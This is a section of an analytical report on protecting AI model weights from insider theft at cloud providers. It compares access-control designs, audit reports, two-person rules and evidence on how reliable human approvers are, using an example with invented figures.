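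A contract gives a provider a financial reason to control its staff and can require prompt notice of a suspected theft. It does less against a theft ordered by the provider's executives, because they would already be risking a scandal and the loss of a large customer. To guard against that, a developer needs evidence that the provider cannot alter, such as attestation reports from hardware that another company makes.

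### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show

Cloud providers often answer questions about staff access by citing a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Anthropic named SOC 2 as an example of the outside validation it wanted at ASL-2 and as one of several frameworks to follow at ASL-3.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report assesses their design on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The company describes its own system and controls, and the auditor compares them with general criteria, such as restricting access to authorized people and removing it when they leave.

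These criteria do not forbid root logins or require a second person to approve each one. A GPU cloud could get a clean report even if 14 engineers could each act alone to copy a tenant's weights, as long as a manager approved each engineer's root key and someone reviewed the list every quarter. The report would be accurate, because the controls worked as described.

Auditors usually test samples. If a provider granted access 1,000 times in a year and one of those grants was improper, an auditor who examined 25 at random would have a 2.5 per cent chance of picking it. Sampling can reveal that staff routinely ignore a rule, but it is likely to miss a single theft.

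An ISO 27001 certificate means that an outside body has found that a company has a working system for managing security risks. The company assesses its risks, chooses its controls and records which of the standard's reference controls it applies, but the certificate does not show how many people can log in to a host.

The full SOC 2 report is more useful than the certificate or a badge on a website. A tenant can usually read it under a confidentiality agreement. The tenant should check whether it covers the bare-metal hosts and the management controllers' network, whether it leaves out subcontractors such as the building's operator, and what exceptions the auditor found. Because the provider supplies the records and pays the auditor, the report is weak evidence about theft by the provider itself.

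A test would be a better way than any of these documents to answer the question that Karnofsky and Habryka left open. Anthropic already plans to have outside specialists simulate insider threats. If a provider agreed, Anthropic could give such a team an ordinary cloud operator's access, put a model with random weights on the host, and see whether the team could copy the weights.

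## The designs compared: who could still copy the weights

No provider appears to have published a test in which outsiders get an operator's access and try to copy a model. Any comparison of the designs therefore mixes confirmed findings with companies' descriptions of themselves.

In every column of the table, the tenant's model is running and the weights are encrypted in storage. In the GPU cloud column, operations staff have root access and can log in to the management controller (BMC). In the bare-metal column, the tenant has removed the provider's accounts from the operating system. In the last column, the tenant also runs the service that holds the decryption key.

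"Tested" means outsiders demonstrated the result or got the provider to confirm it. "Reviewed" means outsiders examined the design without trying to break it. "Claimed" means only the provider or chip maker says so. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the design works.

| Who might copy the weights | No login (AWS) | Approved commands (Google) | Temporary access (Azure) | GPU cloud with standing root | Bare metal, provider shut out | Confidential GPU |
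|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator alone | No (reviewed) | Only in a lockout (claimed) | Unknown | Yes (tested on one cluster) | Yes, through the BMC (inferred) | No (claimed) |
| Two operators together | No (reviewed) | Yes, on teams that can get a shell (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (tested on one cluster) | Yes, through the BMC (inferred) | No (claimed) |
| Someone on the provider's release path | Only with two reviewers (claimed) | Usually only with one reviewer (claimed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No (claimed) |
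| A technician at the rack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Yes, with skill (tested) |
| A thief with one staff account | No (reviewed) | No (claimed) | Unknown | Yes (inferred) | Yes, through the BMC (inferred) | No (claimed) |
| The tenant's own administrator | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
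| The provider as a company | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Only by defeating the hardware (inferred) |

### Where the answers change

The designs differ most in what one operator can do alone. The "yes" for GPU clouds is based on one cluster, where Nanos and colleagues found that a single provider key gave access to every server. Other providers may differ.

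Shutting the provider's operators out of the operating system helps less than it seems to, because they can still log in to the BMC unless the provider puts it behind a broker. Microsoft could easily resolve Azure's "unknown" by saying whether software alone can approve a request for root on a host.

The answers for two operators working together differ because Google lets a few infrastructure teams open a shell with a colleague's approval, while AWS has no shell to open. The difference in risk between the two companies therefore depends on how likely it is that two people on those teams would collude, or that a careless colleague would approve a thief's request.

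The release path matters most on hosts without logins, where an insider can't simply log in and copy the weights. Google usually requires code to be reviewed before it runs, but an emergency override allows unreviewed code. At a GPU cloud where engineers have standing root access, a dishonest engineer has little reason to use the release path. Confidential GPUs prevent the provider's release staff from copying the weights through a release, but the tenant's own build team still could.

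In the technician row, confidential GPUs get a "yes" because researchers have published physical attacks on the processors they depend on. Nobody has published a similar test of the ordinary hosts at AWS, Google or Azure, where the memory may have less protection against a probe, so the row doesn't show that confidential GPUs are easier for a technician to attack.

Tamper-evident seals on servers would add little protection. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a paper on nuclear security, cites a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that the usual inspections would find. Those seals were not designed for servers. A switch that wipes the machine when someone opens it is stronger protection.

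Only the confidential GPU prevents the provider as a company from copying the weights, and only if another company makes the chip. The tenant's own administrator could still copy them under every design, so paying more for a stricter cloud does not reduce the risk from that person.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The table shows who could steal the weights, but not how likely anyone is to try. The following example compares the rules using invented numbers, so its results are not estimates for any real provider.

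Suppose 200 people can each get root on the hosts by acting alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one decides to is about 2 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over five years.

Now suppose that every root session needs a second person, and that people decide to steal the weights independently of each other. A group of 200 contains 19,900 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair decide to steal in the same year is 1 in 100 million. The chance that any pair does so is therefore about 0.02 per cent a year, a hundredth of the original risk. This estimate is slightly too high, because the two thieves would have to find each other, and asking a colleague to help steal a model is dangerous.

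But the thief doesn't need a dishonest partner if the approver isn't paying attention. If approvers carelessly approve one bad request in ten, the yearly risk is a tenth of 2 per cent, or 0.2 per cent. On these numbers, careless approval carries ten times the risk of collusion. A provider would gain more from making approvers read requests properly than from adding a third signature.

The system should also report refused requests to someone outside the team. Otherwise, a thief could keep asking different approvers. If each has a one in ten chance of agreeing, the thief has a better than even chance of success after seven requests.

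### What the sum leaves out

The 0.02 per cent figure assumes that two insiders turn to theft independently, but they may be friends, or the same criminal may recruit both. Bunn and Sagan cite a RAND database of insider crimes in which about 10 per cent of cases were conspiracies. If that share applied to the invented provider, pairs would account for 0.2 per cent a year, ten times the independent figure. The share could be higher where a rule forces thieves to find a partner.

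Security managers tend to discount collusion between insiders. In a survey of nuclear security experts that Bunn and Sagan describe, most thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, but nobody said the same of several insiders working together.

Emergency exceptions add people who can act alone. If five employees can use offline keys, their combined risk is 0.05 per cent, which is more than the risk from independent pairs. Insiders also know when controls are weak, so a cloud operator could wait for an outage. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute that switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the next building kept setting it off. Any employee who wanted to smuggle out nuclear material would have known which day to choose.

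The release path and the tenant's administrators remain too. Suppose 300 engineers can submit changes to the host software and reviewers miss one malicious change in ten. That adds 0.3 per cent a year. Ten tenant administrators who can each decrypt the weights add another 0.1 per cent. The rough totals are:

| Route, with invented inputs | Root for one person alone | Root with a second approver | No login |
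|---|---|---|---|
| 200 operators acting alone | 2% | – | – |
| An operator and a careless approver | – | 0.2% | – |
| Operators recruited in pairs | – | 0.2% | – |
| Five holders of emergency keys | – | 0.05% | – |
| 300 software authors and a careless reviewer | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ten tenant administrators | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total per year | 2.4% | 0.85% | 0.4% |

Requiring a second approver removes about two-thirds of the risk, far less than the hundredfold cut expected from the simple calculation. Removing the administrative login roughly halves what is left. A quarter of the risk that then remains comes from the tenant's own staff, and the tenant can reduce that share without the provider's help.

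Stolen accounts could add more risk than everything in the table. If an outsider had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of taking over each of the 200 accounts, the yearly risk with unilateral root would be 18 per cent. Requiring approval would cut this to 1.8 per cent if approvers passed one bad request in ten and the outsider had not also taken over an approver's computer. Hardware security keys make accounts much harder to take over, so providers should not rely on approval alone.

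### How attentive are second checkers?

These results depend heavily on the one in ten rate, and there is little direct evidence on it. Scott Sagan recalled at a 2017 event that when he and Bunn began working on the subject, "we actually lacked good, empirical work on insider threats" (transcript of CISAC's *Insider Threats*, 2017). Much of the useful evidence comes from other fields.

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse had already seen or heard the first nurse's answer, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

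*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29 per cent. If a cloud's approvers stopped only 29 per cent of malicious requests, the invented provider's risk would fall from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent, not to 0.2 per cent. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that reviewers of the wider research have found too little evidence to say whether double-checking works, partly because most studies did not measure whether the checks were independent.

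Routine seems to explain much of the inattention. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, the second check was "performative at best". Nurses were short of time, and one saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had been correct on Wednesday. An approver who sees the same engineer request the same access every week is in a similar position. Approvers at a cloud provider could do even worse, because a thief will try to make a request look normal, whereas nurses are looking for honest mistakes.

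Providers can design the check so that the second person has to do some work. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes ISE-T, a research system in which two administrators separately make the same change on copies of a machine. The system applies the change only if the results match. When its designers asked users to plant back doors, each user chose a different method or place, and the system detected every back door.

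ISE-T doubles the labour, and two colluding administrators could agree to install the same back door. It compares changes, so it might not detect an administrator who only copied a file. It would suit edits to a key policy or a host's settings better than repair sessions in which someone can read the weights.

### Can a second person make corruption easier?

Adding a second official can backfire if the two can talk to each other. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports a bribery game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A participant could offer an official a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject it, or accept it and then decide whether to do the briber a favour in return. The favour gave the briber 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's loss came either from other participants or from a donation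 to Doctors Without Borders.

In some versions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice was imposed, so either official could block a corrupt deal. Single officials completed 25 per cent of the possible corrupt deals. If the members of a pair had decided independently, the figure would have been about 6 per cent. Pairs completed 47 per cent when each member received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they split it. Schikora concluded from the results and the messages that pairs were better at working out how to profit from cooperating with the briber.

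The game had no police and no chance of dismissal, and the instructions never mentioned corruption. The same people played together for ten rounds, so they had time to build trust. Other results are mixed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the briber's side and found no effect in a single round but lower bribes over repeated rounds. These experiments can't predict how cloud engineers will behave, but they give good reason to doubt that two people decide independently. They also suggest choosing an approver whom the requester can't contact privately.

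Keeping the approver's identity secret also helps protect them from coercion. Pedersen describes the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, in which an employee told the robbers which two guards knew the parts of the vault's combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over the guards and forced them to open the vault. A gang could similarly use a published on-call rota to identify approvers.

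### When the rule exists only on paper

Even a well-designed rule has to be enforced. After the contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents from the US National Security Agency, the agency banned anyone from entering its data centres and machine rooms alone. It aimed to have this and 39 other security measures in place by June 2015.

In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the NSA had only partly introduced two-person access. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Two years later, the agency's own inspector general found that it still had not properly introduced two-person access, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). More than eight years after the Snowden leaks, *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress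 Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) described a report to Congress that identified the same shortcoming.

The NSA had an unusually strong motive to fix the problem, and inspectors kept returning to check. A GPU cloud may have neither the motive nor the inspections. If a provider says it has a two-person rule, the tenant should ask for evidence that software or door controls enforce it.

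The 2016 audit also found that the NSA had not reduced its number of privileged users. That number can affect risk as much as an approval requirement does. With the invented yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 per person, 14 people who each hold root alone create a yearly risk of 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for 200 people whose approvers pass one bad request in ten.

Reducing headcount has a limit, which Bunn and Sagan have debated for guards at nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that more guards may produce less security, partly because a larger force is more likely to include someone who would help an attacker. Bunn agrees about that risk in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, but replies that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. A GPU cloud with one engineer on duty at night has the same problem.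 The operator can give that engineer only commands that cannot expose the weights, and leave any repair that needs root until a second person is available.
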